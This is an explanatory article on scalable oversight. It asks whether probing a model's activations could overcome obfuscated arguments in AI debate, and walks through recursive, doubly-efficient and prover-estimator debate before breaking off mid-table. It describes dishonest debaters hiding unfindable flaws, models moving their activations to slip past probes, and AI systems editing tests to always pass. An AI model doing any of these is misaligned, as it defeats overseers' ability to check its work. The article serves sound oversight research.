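# Does inspecting a model's internals avoid the obfuscation problem of AI debate?

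## Two ways to check a model: its arguments and its internals

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. One proposed approach is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a weaker judge, usually a human, decides between them. Another is interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, which lets an overseer examine the network as well as its answer. A known weakness of debate is that a dishonest debater can offer an obfuscated argument, which has a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate, although both know the conclusion is false. An overseer who could tell from the network that the debater does not believe its own conclusion might not need to locate the flaw. Whether this would solve the problem depends on how each method works and what it can miss.

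*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes three stages in which supervising an AI gets harder. At first, a person can demonstrate the task, such as moving a robot gripper. Next, the person can't demonstrate the task but can still recognise a good performance, such as a robot doing a backflip. Finally, the AI's answers have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this last stage from ordinary research, in which an AI agent carries out a quantitative social science project and writes a paper. The agent may have computed hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and reported the most surprising one, and even an expert would have trouble judging the whole output directly.

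The supervisor's verdict often also serves as the reward in training, so a supervisor who misses cheating reinforces it. Li and colleagues point to software training environments with small set-up mistakes, where AI systems learned to edit the tests so that they always pass. Some of those systems later acted dishonestly in settings unrelated to code. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that an overseer needs a method that stays reliable with far fewer resources than the system has, even when the overseer cannot reproduce the system's computation.

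### Debate and recursive debate

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues designed, both debaters see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater gains by exposing flaws in the other's case. The proposal depends on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question.

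*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates debate with a software example. One AI writes a large pull request, a set of changes to shared code, and a second AI reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder responds by tracing the function step by step on that input to the right value. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library function, saying that the library does not behave that way. The coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. The human judge can now settle the debate by checking a version number, without having understood the pull request.

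AI review of code is already routine. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reported that OpenAI's review model checks every internal pull request. This is assisted review rather than debate, because it involves no zero-sum contest.

The version number can stand for the whole pull request only because the reviewer chose it. The reviewer wins by exposing a fault, so it has an incentive to steer towards the weakest point it knows of. If the coder is right even there, a stronger objection elsewhere is unlikely. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation, yet one game between strong players is evidence about which move was best. A debater that drops its line of argument for a new one loses, which keeps the record short enough to judge.

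Recursive debate requires this narrowing. The debaters split a claim into subclaims and pursue only one disputed subclaim at each level. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the work at OpenAI in 2019 that led to this rule. In free-form debates between people, the dishonest debater dodged questions and drew attention away from the weak parts of the case, and judges lost track of which objections had been answered. The team therefore adopted a fixed procedure. Each debater supports a position with two to four claims, in 250 characters at most, and raises objections to the other side's argument. The other side concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and this repeats until a fixed depth, where the judge rules on a narrow claim. Whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate.

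Debate can greatly reduce the judge's work. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below 2²⁰, roughly a million, and gives a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is too, and Bob names it. Alice splits that half again. After twenty rounds a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. A range of N numbers takes about log₂ N rounds, so doubling the range adds one round. Irving and colleagues generalise this using complexity theory. They consider a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With optimal play, debate lets this judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who checks answers directly can settle only problems in NP, those whose solutions are quick to verify.

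But Bob has to know which half is wrong. Irving and colleagues assumed in this analysis that debaters have unlimited computing power, so he always knows. Real debaters have limited computing power, and obfuscated arguments work because of those limits. The experiment in the 2018 paper did not test this problem, because nobody had to search a long argument for its flaw. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy was 59.4% when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when two debaters who saw the full image took turns choosing them. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), describes the debaters' extra knowledge as a stand-in for greater ability.

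### Activations and probes

A debate transcript contains only what the debaters said. The network that generated the text also produced activations, the numbers its inner layers compute as it processes an input. Each layer produces a long list of these numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect one property, such as dishonesty, from such a list.

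The simplest kind is linear. Write h for the activations at one layer and one token. The probe has a weight for each entry of h, together the vector w, and one further number b, the bias:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the sigmoid maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. If this score exceeds a threshold τ, the probe flags the input. A researcher collects examples with known labels, such as honest and dishonest statements, records the model's activations on them, and fits w and b by logistic regression so that dishonest examples score near 1 and honest ones near 0. A linear probe can separate the two groups only if a flat boundary runs between their activations. For that reason, *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of probes that detect a model's errors, treats a linear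 probe's success as evidence that the network encodes the property.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines its linear probe as the average of w·h over all the tokens of a prompt, and also tests small neural networks in its place. All of these are latent-space monitors, meaning detectors that use a model's activations and not its output alone.

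A two-dimensional example is enough to show how a probe can succeed and fail. Let w = (2, −1) and b = −1, and take eight invented statements, four of which are lies.

| Statement | h | w·h + b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie 1 | (3, 1) | 4 | 0.98 |
| Lie 2 | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Lie 3 | (2, 2) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Lie 4 | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 |
| Honest 1 | (2, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Honest 2 | (1, 1.5) | −0.5 | 0.38 |
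| Honest 3 | (1, 3) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Honest 4 | (0, 2) | −3 | 0.05 |

With τ = 0.5, the boundary is the line on which the second activation equals twice the first minus one. The probe flags three of the four lies, a true positive rate of 75%, and one of the four honest statements, a false positive rate of 25%. Raising τ to 0.85 removes the false alarm but also misses Lie 3, so the true positive rate drops to 50% and the false positive rate to 0%. At τ = 0.25, the probe flags every lie and half of the honest statements. Researchers often summarize performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Here the lie scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairings of a lie with an honest statement, so the AUROC is 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

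A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many bad cases when false alarms must be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a linear probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 56.8% of the bad cases at a false positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. Overseers care about rates that low because 2% of 10,000 innocent turns is 200 false alarms. The probe in this test also read activations from one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of another, Gemini. The results therefore measure how deception registers in a second network and provide little evidence about the deceiver's own internal state.

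An experiment in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what debate needs. It used two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them is lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts have an identical structure, and a reader can't tell from the text which denial is the lie. A probe that combined activations from several layers and tokens flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The researchers knew which model had the goal because they knew how each was trained, but a judge in a debate doesn't have that kind of information.

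### An alarm or a training signal

An overseer can use a detector as an alarm on a finished model. Google DeepMind does this to counter misuse. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings shaped the probes that now run on public versions of Gemini. A score above the threshold can trigger a countermeasure without changing the model's weights. The method takes little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway, but probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team changed the probes' design. Alain and Bengio (2016), who introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, intended it only for measurement. They likened probes to thermometers and trained them without altering the network.

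When a detector is used in training, its output changes the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses probe scores as the only alignment signal, so each update pushes the model's activations towards the side of the boundary that the probe classifies as honest or harmless. In the toy example, such training could stop the probe from flagging Lie 1 in two ways. The model could stop telling the lie, or it could keep telling it while its activations move from (3, 1) to (3, 6), where the score is 0.27. Researchers call the second outcome obfuscated activations.

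A probe used as an alarm can easily become part of training. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, observe that giving a deception detector to the people who label training data amounts to training on the detector, because their labels shape the reward. Selection has a similar effect. A developer who discards every model the probe flags and keeps the first one to pass is selecting for models that pass the probe, even if the probe plays no part in the reward. Debate in its original form is also a training method, with the judge's decision as the debaters' reward. If the judge consults a probe before deciding, the probe becomes part of the training signal.

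Researchers disagree about whether developers should ever deliberately train on a model's internals. Critics want to keep interpretability as a test that no model has trained on, so that it can still expose a bad one. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, calls this the strongest concern he sees. He replies that all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour, and that whether internals make a worse proxy than outputs depends on facts that nobody has yet established.

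### A weak and a strong version of the question

The weak version of the question is whether a model's internals can mislead or defeat an overseer who inspects them at all. One solid case of a model that learned to lie without its probe detecting it would be enough for a yes. The strong version is whether interpretability has the same obfuscation problem as debate, with the same cause. In debate, a flawed argument takes little computation to make, but finding the flaw takes more than either side has. If a probe fails because its labels were wrong, or because training moved the activations across the probe's decision boundary, the cause is different, and the failure would leave the strong version open.

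An overseer's options depend on why an inspection fails. Better labels might fix an inaccurate probe, and a developer can choose not to train the model on the probe's outputs. Neither measure would help if the mechanism, the internal computation that produces the model's output, were too hard for anyone to find even with access to every weight and activation.

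## Why a false argument can contain a flaw that no debater can find

Experiments in which people played the AI systems made obfuscated arguments a practical worry. The OpenAI team that devised the recursive rules held its debates over problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little calculation. In an example from Barnes and colleagues, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. A judge who knew much less physics than either debater had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, rather than just more often than some weaker baseline, because they wanted honesty to have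 a systematic advantage.

The researchers kept changing the rules as dishonest debaters found ways around them. One trick was to exploit an ambiguous term, such as using "the iceberg" to mean the ice and its air bubble in one part of an argument and the ice alone in another, so that the debater could defend whichever claim was attacked. The researchers countered this with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is in dispute, so it can't adjust its definition to fit. With human players, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate can stand in for the copy.

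Under another rule, which Barnes explained in an interview with Filan (2021), the host of the podcast AXRP, a debater can give up a small part of its score to choose where the debate goes next. An honest debater who has spotted a mistake can do this several times, since it wins the points back when it reaches the mistake. A dishonest debater who faces a sound argument loses points without ever finding a mistake. The judge no longer has to guess which of two physicists to believe, but the rule works only if the debaters know where the mistakes are.

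Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying. They published three such arguments, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, each drawn as a tree in which subclaims support the claims above them. At all the early branching points it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it short of looking at every node. The team already accepted only judges who got five out of five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong. Better judges would not have helped, because the debaters could not find the flaw.

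Several years before Barnes and Christiano's work, Irving and others had pointed out the theoretical possibility that the best strategy in a debate takes more computation than the debaters have. Barnes and Christiano claimed only to have newly observed that people arguing in ordinary language could often create such situations, in a form that was hard to tell from honest debating.

### Two arguments that look alike to a judge

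A long argument with a hidden mistake would do little harm if judges could recognise that type of argument and dismiss it. Barnes and Christiano found no way to do this, because some honest arguments have almost the same outward features. They set out conditions for both types of argument.

| | Obfuscated argument | Honest argument that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| What both debaters know | The conclusion is false | The conclusion is true |
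| Sensitivity to error | A small number of flawed steps makes the argument invalid | A small number of flawed steps would make it invalid |
| Size | Too large for a naive search to be likely to find a flaw | Too large for a random search to find a flaw if there were one |
| What the opponent tells the judge | Any given step has a small chance of being wrong | Enough steps are wrong to sink the argument, but the opponent can't say which |
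| What happens when the judge checks one step | The step is almost always correct | The step is always correct |

The honest debater must also be unable to convince the judge that an opponent would have found a flaw if one existed. If the judge could be sure of that, an opponent's failure to point to a mistake would be good evidence that there was none. The honest debater may fail to convince the judge because the claim is false, because nobody knows whether it is true, or because it is true but the reason for believing it doesn't fit into a debate, such as an intuition built up over many similar problems.

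The judge then has no good policy. If the judge trusts every argument that nobody can refute, they will accept false conclusions, and debate will lose its soundness, the property that false claims rarely win. But distrusting all such arguments means rejecting true conclusions too, so debate would lose its completeness, the property that a true claim can win when someone defends it honestly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. Barnes told Filan that draws worried the team as much as losses, because a method that mostly ends in draws gives no usable training signal.

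The honest arguments in the physics debates were long too. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for two of them, and each had about 30 nodes with less than half the tree expanded. At the bottom of the tree, where the judge has to rule, the two sides' positions were close. In the largest disagreement, one debater put the chance that a claim was right at about 100% and the other at 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a point of physics, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

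Such small differences matter because they compound. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 30 independent steps are all right. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. At 96% per step, it is about 29%. A difference of three percentage points per step, too small for a lay judge to settle, can therefore determine whether the conclusion is probably supported.

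Barnes and Christiano looked for signs that would identify an obfuscated argument, but found that honest debaters show them too. An obfuscated argument differs from the debater's real reasons for its belief, but so does an honest one when an expert reaches an answer through shortcuts and instincts, as experts often do, and then has to build a different, longer case for a judge who doesn't share them. Length therefore doesn't separate the two either. One reader of their post suggested that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the grounds for suspicion would be hard to defend. A physicist, for example, may feel that one approach to a problem will get messy and another will stay clean, but have only years of solving problems to cite as evidence.

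### RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it is composite (not prime). Finding the two primes is much harder, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

A test can show that a number has factors without finding any of them, because primes satisfy conditions that composite numbers tend to fail. If p is prime and does not divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Try this on 91 with a = 2. Since 2¹² = 4,096 = 45 × 91 + 1, dividing 2¹² by 91 leaves a remainder of 1. And since 90 = 7 × 12 + 6, the number 2⁹⁰ = (2¹²)⁷ × 2⁶ leaves the same remainder as 2⁶, which is 64. If 91 were prime, the remainder would be 1, so 91 is composite. The calculation did not use its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues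 use when they retell the example, refines this idea and runs fast even on very large numbers.

Now let two debaters answer the question "Does RSA-2048 have any prime factors?", not counting the number itself. The honest debater reports that a primality test T has found it composite, and supports the test with a proof in two steps:

1. Lemma L is true.
2. If L is true, T is always right when it calls a number composite.

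The dishonest debater answers that there are no prime factors. It names a number X, of such a size that both debaters are about equally unsure of what lies on either side, and offers two steps of its own:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

Both debaters have run the test, so both know that at least one of the dishonest steps is false. The honest debater has to choose which one to challenge, but it can't do so reliably. If it could choose correctly for any X, it could factor the number. It would ask whether a prime factor lies below the midpoint of a range, keep the half that contains the smallest one, and ask again. For 91, the smallest prime factor can't exceed the square root, so it lies somewhere from 2 to 9. The answers would show that it is not below 6, that it is below 8, and that it is not below 7, so it must be 7. The smaller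 factor of RSA-2048 lies below 2¹⁰²⁴, so about 1,024 such answers would identify it. Neither debater can factor the number, so neither can give those answers.

The honest debater can only tell the judge that one of the two steps must be wrong, because its own proof is good. The dishonest debater can say the same about the primality proof, that some step must fail even though it doesn't know which. If the debate continues and the honest debater picks a half at random each time, the range shrinks until the judge can test it. That range almost certainly contains no factor, so the dishonest debater's last claim is true and the debate fails to refute its false answer.

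The two arguments aren't perfectly symmetric. If the judge kept checking, every step of the honest proof would hold up, but a very small fraction of checks on the dishonest argument would find a factor. To tell the two apart this way, the judge would need to make enough checks to be confident that the honest proof has no errors at all.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look very different. A proof that a primality test works is fairly short, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that finding a mistake in it would be far easier than factoring a 617-digit number. Failure to find a mistake would then be evidence for the proof but not for the claim about factors. A judge could also learn to reject any argument that depends on a hard search like factoring. Barnes and Christiano expect the real difficulty to come from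 false arguments that have no such recognisable feature, and note that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

### Knowing that a conclusion is false and knowing where its argument fails

In the prime-counting game, Bob always knew which half of Alice's count was wrong. The RSA example differs only in that Bob doesn't know where the error is. He still knows that the conclusion is false, but a debater can know that without knowing where the argument fails.

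Suppose an argument has n steps that together imply a conclusion C. If C is false, at least one step is false, but logic alone doesn't show which. If there is a single flaw among a million steps and nothing indicates where it is, each step is equally suspect. Finding the flaw takes about 20 correct yes-or-no answers, as many as Bob needed in his game with Alice, and a debater can't get any of them just from being certain that C is false.

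This can happen without any cryptography. Barnes ran into it while playing both sides of a debate about whether two pipes squirt water equally far. She was confident that they must if no energy is lost, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, which says that a fluid has lower pressure where it flows faster. The principle seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure and should therefore squirt water further. On the honest side, Barnes was pretty sure that this was wrong because the conclusion violated conservation of energy, but the violation did not show which step was flawed, and she could not find the flaw herself.

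Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on the judge deciding this case from the perpetual motion argument alone, even though it is short and persuasive. The judge would have to weigh two whole arguments against each other, which recursive debate was meant to avoid, and Barnes and colleagues doubted that judges could do this on subjects they don't understand.

Experts are often in Barnes's position. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts can be justified in 90% confidence far more often than they can write, in reasonable time, an argument that earns 90% confidence from a layperson at every step. Experts use concepts that make their reasoning compact, and may trust those concepts from experience rather than proof. A neural network trained on a vast amount of data could have this problem to a greater degree. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because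 it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a recursive debate, the model would have to state how well the rule did on each half of the training data, then split each half again. An efficient model would have learned that the rule works without keeping those records, so it could not walk a judge through the evidence.

The problem therefore arises only when the model's concepts let it answer the question quickly, but someone can build an argument so unlike those concepts that they don't help the model find the argument's flaws. When the argument follows the model's own understanding, the model may well identify the flawed branch immediately. The debate can then go ahead as planned, provided the judge has reason to believe the model would identify the flaw.

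### How much random checking can find

A debater who doesn't know where the flaw is can still guess. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, concludes that an opponent facing an obfuscated argument "can do no better than random guessing". The chance that a guess finds a flaw depends on both the number of flaws and the number of steps in the argument.

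If one step in a million-step argument is flawed, checking 300 steps chosen at random has a 0.03% chance of finding it. Each recursive debate follows one path to a single step, so 300 checks mean roughly 300 debates over the same argument. If a fraction f of the steps is flawed, each check misses with probability 1 − f, so the chance that at least one of 300 checks finds a flaw is very nearly 1 − (1 − f)³⁰⁰.

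| Flawed steps in a million | Share flawed | Chance that 300 checks find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 95% |

If 1% of the steps are flawed, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding a flaw. That chance is about the same whether the argument has a million steps or a billion. If there is only one flaw, the number of checks needed grows in proportion to the argument's length. In an argument of a million steps, the judge would have to check 950,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

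Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters can't be relied on to find flaws, an overseer can trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. This is the case if the argument is small enough for the checks to find a single flaw, or if it is robust, meaning that only many flaws could make its conclusion wrong. A long proof in which every line depends on the one before meets neither condition, but a finding that rests on thousands of separate observations might meet the second.

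An argument of the small kind can still be much too long for a person to read. The relevant limit is the amount of computation used in training, which determines how many steps can be checked. But an overseer who can check nearly every step has little use for the back-and-forth of a debate. The debaters could write out their arguments in full, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could check them for errors.

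The loss is easiest to see in complexity theory. With cross-examination, the OpenAI team had extended the PSPACE result of Irving and colleagues, which assumes debaters of unlimited power, to the larger class NEXP. NEXP includes problems whose shortest proofs are exponentially long, so a short debate could in principle establish the conclusion of an argument too long for anyone to write down. For debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano put the limit of debate at MA, the class of problems in which one party writes out a whole proof of manageable length and a judge, who may use random choices, checks it. They had never expected debaters to have unlimited power, but they had hoped that a model's clever internal representations would let it navigate an enormous argument anyway. They came to regard that hope as too optimistic.

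### How serious the problem is

The experimental evidence is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. Barnes told Filan that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown" that dishonest debaters can produce such arguments at will. Her team had come up with a number of them and judged from these that a person could get good at making them, but had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes has since acknowledged that her honest debaters may have used poor tactics and might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in earlier experiments, but they cite these same experiments, so their remark is not additional evidence.

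Later experiments have not settled the matter. Irving considers the work on scalable oversight since then "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and has called for more experiments with people and for datasets that probe obfuscated arguments directly. A recent study shows why ordinary debate experiments may tell us little about obfuscation. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges made 507 decisions across five experiments, and debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is encouraging for debate as a way of correcting mistaken beliefs. But each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, which is too short to hide one bad step among thousands, so debate could do well in this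 format and still fail on long arguments. The accuracy is also far below the OpenAI team's 90% target, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

Some researchers doubt that the problem matters much for now. Jan Leike, who then co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote in 2023 that he did not understand why it had changed many people's minds so much. He thought there had never been good reason to expect debate and related methods to scale without limit. He did not expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle for a while on some of the tasks he cared about most, particularly alignment research.

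Leike's position is closer to that of Barnes and Christiano than it sounds. They called the problem a possibly important "quantitative limitation", meaning that debate works up to some size of argument and fails beyond it. They and Leike disagree about how much useful work falls within that limit. Leike thought that systems could do a good deal of alignment research before the arguments for it grew too large or too delicate to check. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions already have no justification small or robust enough. No published experiment measures how often the arguments behind real research results or decisions are of the kind that random checks would miss, so Leike's expectation is reasonable but untested.

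Barnes and Christiano see two ways to handle decisions beyond the limit. Developers could restrict debate to a class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find the flaws. Prover-estimator debate, in which one side must assign probabilities to the other's subclaims, is an attempt to make debate safe against arguments outside such a class. Alternatively, developers could find grounds to trust the representations and rules of thumb that a model has learned from data, without requiring the model to justify them step by step in each case. Barnes and Christiano had in mind a method called learning the prior, which is meant to help people trust how a model generalises. Reading a debater's beliefs from its activations would also draw on what the model has learned. An overseer who did this successfully would know that the debater rejects its own conclusion, but not which step is wrong.

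## What debate can do about such flaws without reading the model

Since Barnes and Christiano described the problem, researchers have designed several debate protocols that stop a dishonest debater from winning with an argument whose flaw nobody can find. These protocols need no access to the model's activations. Each has a drawback, usually that it can't accept some honest answers, and reading the model's internals could still help with those answers.

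### Writing out the whole argument

The simplest protection is to forbid the debater from leaving anything out. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras took this approach in 2024 with doubly-efficient debate, which has no recursion. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post by the method's designers, describes the protocol. Alice, the first debater, carries out the task and writes down everything she does, in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob, the second debater, points to one step he claims is wrong. The judge checks that step, and the result decides the debate.

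The designers' example is a review of the research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The AI has to find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and combine what remains. Deciding whether a flaw is "clear" takes human judgement, so a full check would require a person to look at every study. In the debate, Alice predicts what an expert would decide about each study, and a person checks only the prediction Bob disputes. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. The honest debater needs at most a logarithmic factor more computation than the task takes, even if the opponent uses far more.

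Obfuscation fails here because Bob can read the whole transcript and check each step himself. To argue in this format that RSA-2048 has no factors, Alice would need a line for every possible factor, and she can't write that many.

The drawback is the length of the transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that in the software example, the coder would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The transcript can be much longer for a model that relies on rules of thumb, as in Barnes's example. According to the post, a transcript people could check might then be about as long as the entire training dataset.

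Recursion would shorten the transcript. Suppose an AI solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step takes another 1,000 to justify to a person. The full transcript has a million steps. If Bob first picks one of the AI's own steps and Alice expands only that one, she writes 2,000 steps. But Bob has to know which of the first thousand to pick, and Alice can fill them with claims neither debater can evaluate. The post suggests letting Bob challenge Alice with related problems in which he has planted the solution, to test whether she can solve problems of that type at all. It reports cases where this works and cases where it doesn't.

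### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true, and Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. The procedure that Brown-Cohen and colleagues define runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small initial reward if it matches her answer.
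2. Alice declares Bob's probability too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob assigns a probability to every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw picks one combination according to Bob's probabilities. That combination makes the original claim either true (1) or false (0). Alice gains the difference between this value and Bob's earlier probability if she named the right direction, and loses it if she named the wrong one.
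5. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with that subclaim and Bob's probability for it.
6. At the bottom, the human judge rules on the last subclaim, and Alice gains or loses the difference between the ruling and Bob's probability in the same way.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The stakes also rise by a fixed factor, ρ, from each round to the next.

Step 4 penalizes Bob for contradicting himself. Suppose he gives a claim a probability of 20% and then gives its subclaims probabilities that together imply 70%. If Alice said 20% was too low, she gains 0.5 on average, before any adjustment for the round's stakes. To avoid this, Bob has to keep his probabilities consistent down to a subclaim that the judge can check.

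Suppose a million-step argument has a single flaw that neither debater can locate. Alice divides the argument into ten parts, picks one and divides it into ten, and so on for six rounds. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of 0. He doesn't know which part contains the flaw, so he gives each part a 10% chance of being flawed. These probabilities are consistent because every combination he considers possible has exactly one flawed part. He considers the part Alice picks 90% likely to be sound, and he gives each of its ten pieces a 1% chance of containing the flaw. After six rounds they reach a single step that Bob considers 99.9999% likely to be right.

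Alice can call that figure too low. She will nearly always be right and gain a millionth of the stake, but one time in a million the step she chose will be the flawed one and she will lose almost all of it, so her average gain is zero. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have had to guess where the flaw was, and would almost certainly have lost. Here he only has to report his uncertainty honestly, and Alice can't profit on average unless she knows more about the flaw's location than his probabilities reflect.

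Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works against any strategy Alice might use. Their soundness result is that, for each such strategy, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average payoff at or below

P(Alice's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where d is the number of rounds and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more. Bob may consult Alice's strategy as he computes, so he can draw on whatever she knows. His cost is still considerable. It grows with 1/η², and the bound also contains a factor of 2^(3q), which for ten subclaims per round is about a billion. Simple cases like the one above need far less, but in general the number of subclaims per round has to stay small.

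By the completeness result for honest arguments, if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, however powerful. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an Alice who meets these conditions and is always right earns at least 1/256 on average. An Alice who is right half the time earns at most 1/512 plus the margin, provided Bob plays well. Because the guarantee is about averages, the judge can still reward the wrong debater in a particular debate, but over many debates Alice does best by answering correctly.

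### Stable and unstable arguments

An argument is stable if its conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define this precisely using the same number ρ. Suppose errors enter the answers to the subclaims, so that each answer, taken on its own, is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε, for every ε and however the errors are correlated.

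This is the definition in the July 2026 version. The first preprint defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, which led to an error in the main theorem. Three of the paper's authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found the error and fixed it by using the probability of each subclaim on its own.

Their example of a stable argument is a claim that most studies of a drug show that it works. If 20 of 30 studies are favourable, at least five of those 20 would have to be wrong before the favourable ones stopped being a majority. If each is wrong with probability ε, the expected number of errors among them is 20ε, so the probability of five or more errors is at most 20ε / 5, or 4ε. This makes the argument 4-stable. A proof with 30 steps that all have to be right is much more fragile. If each step is wrong with probability ε and no two errors ever occur together,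 the proof fails with probability 30ε.

| | Majority of studies, two-thirds favourable | Proof that needs every step |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest ρ for 30 subclaims | 4 | 30 |
| Worst chance of a changed conclusion if ε = 1% | 4% | 30% |
| Smallest ρ for 300 subclaims | 4 | 300 |
| Worst chance of a changed conclusion if ε = 1% | 4% | 100% |

A dishonest Bob can exploit this fragility. Suppose Alice makes a true claim and the judge rules after only one split. With ρ set to 4, an honest Alice should earn at least 1/4², or 0.0625. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0, then looks for estimates of the subclaims that are consistent with that.

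If the claim rests on the 30 studies, Bob has to pretend that five of the 20 favourable ones are wrong. Even if he spreads the doubt evenly, he has to give each of the 20 a 75% chance of being right. Alice picks one, says his figure is too low, and gains 0.25 when the judge confirms the study, so Bob loses more than he would have by being honest.

If the claim rests on a 30-step proof, Bob needs to pretend that only one step is wrong, so he can give each step about a 97% chance of being right. Alice knows that all the steps are right, but she gains only 1/30 whichever one she picks.

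| Alice's argument | Bob's estimate of the conclusion | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| True, rests on the studies | 1 (honest) | 0.0625 |
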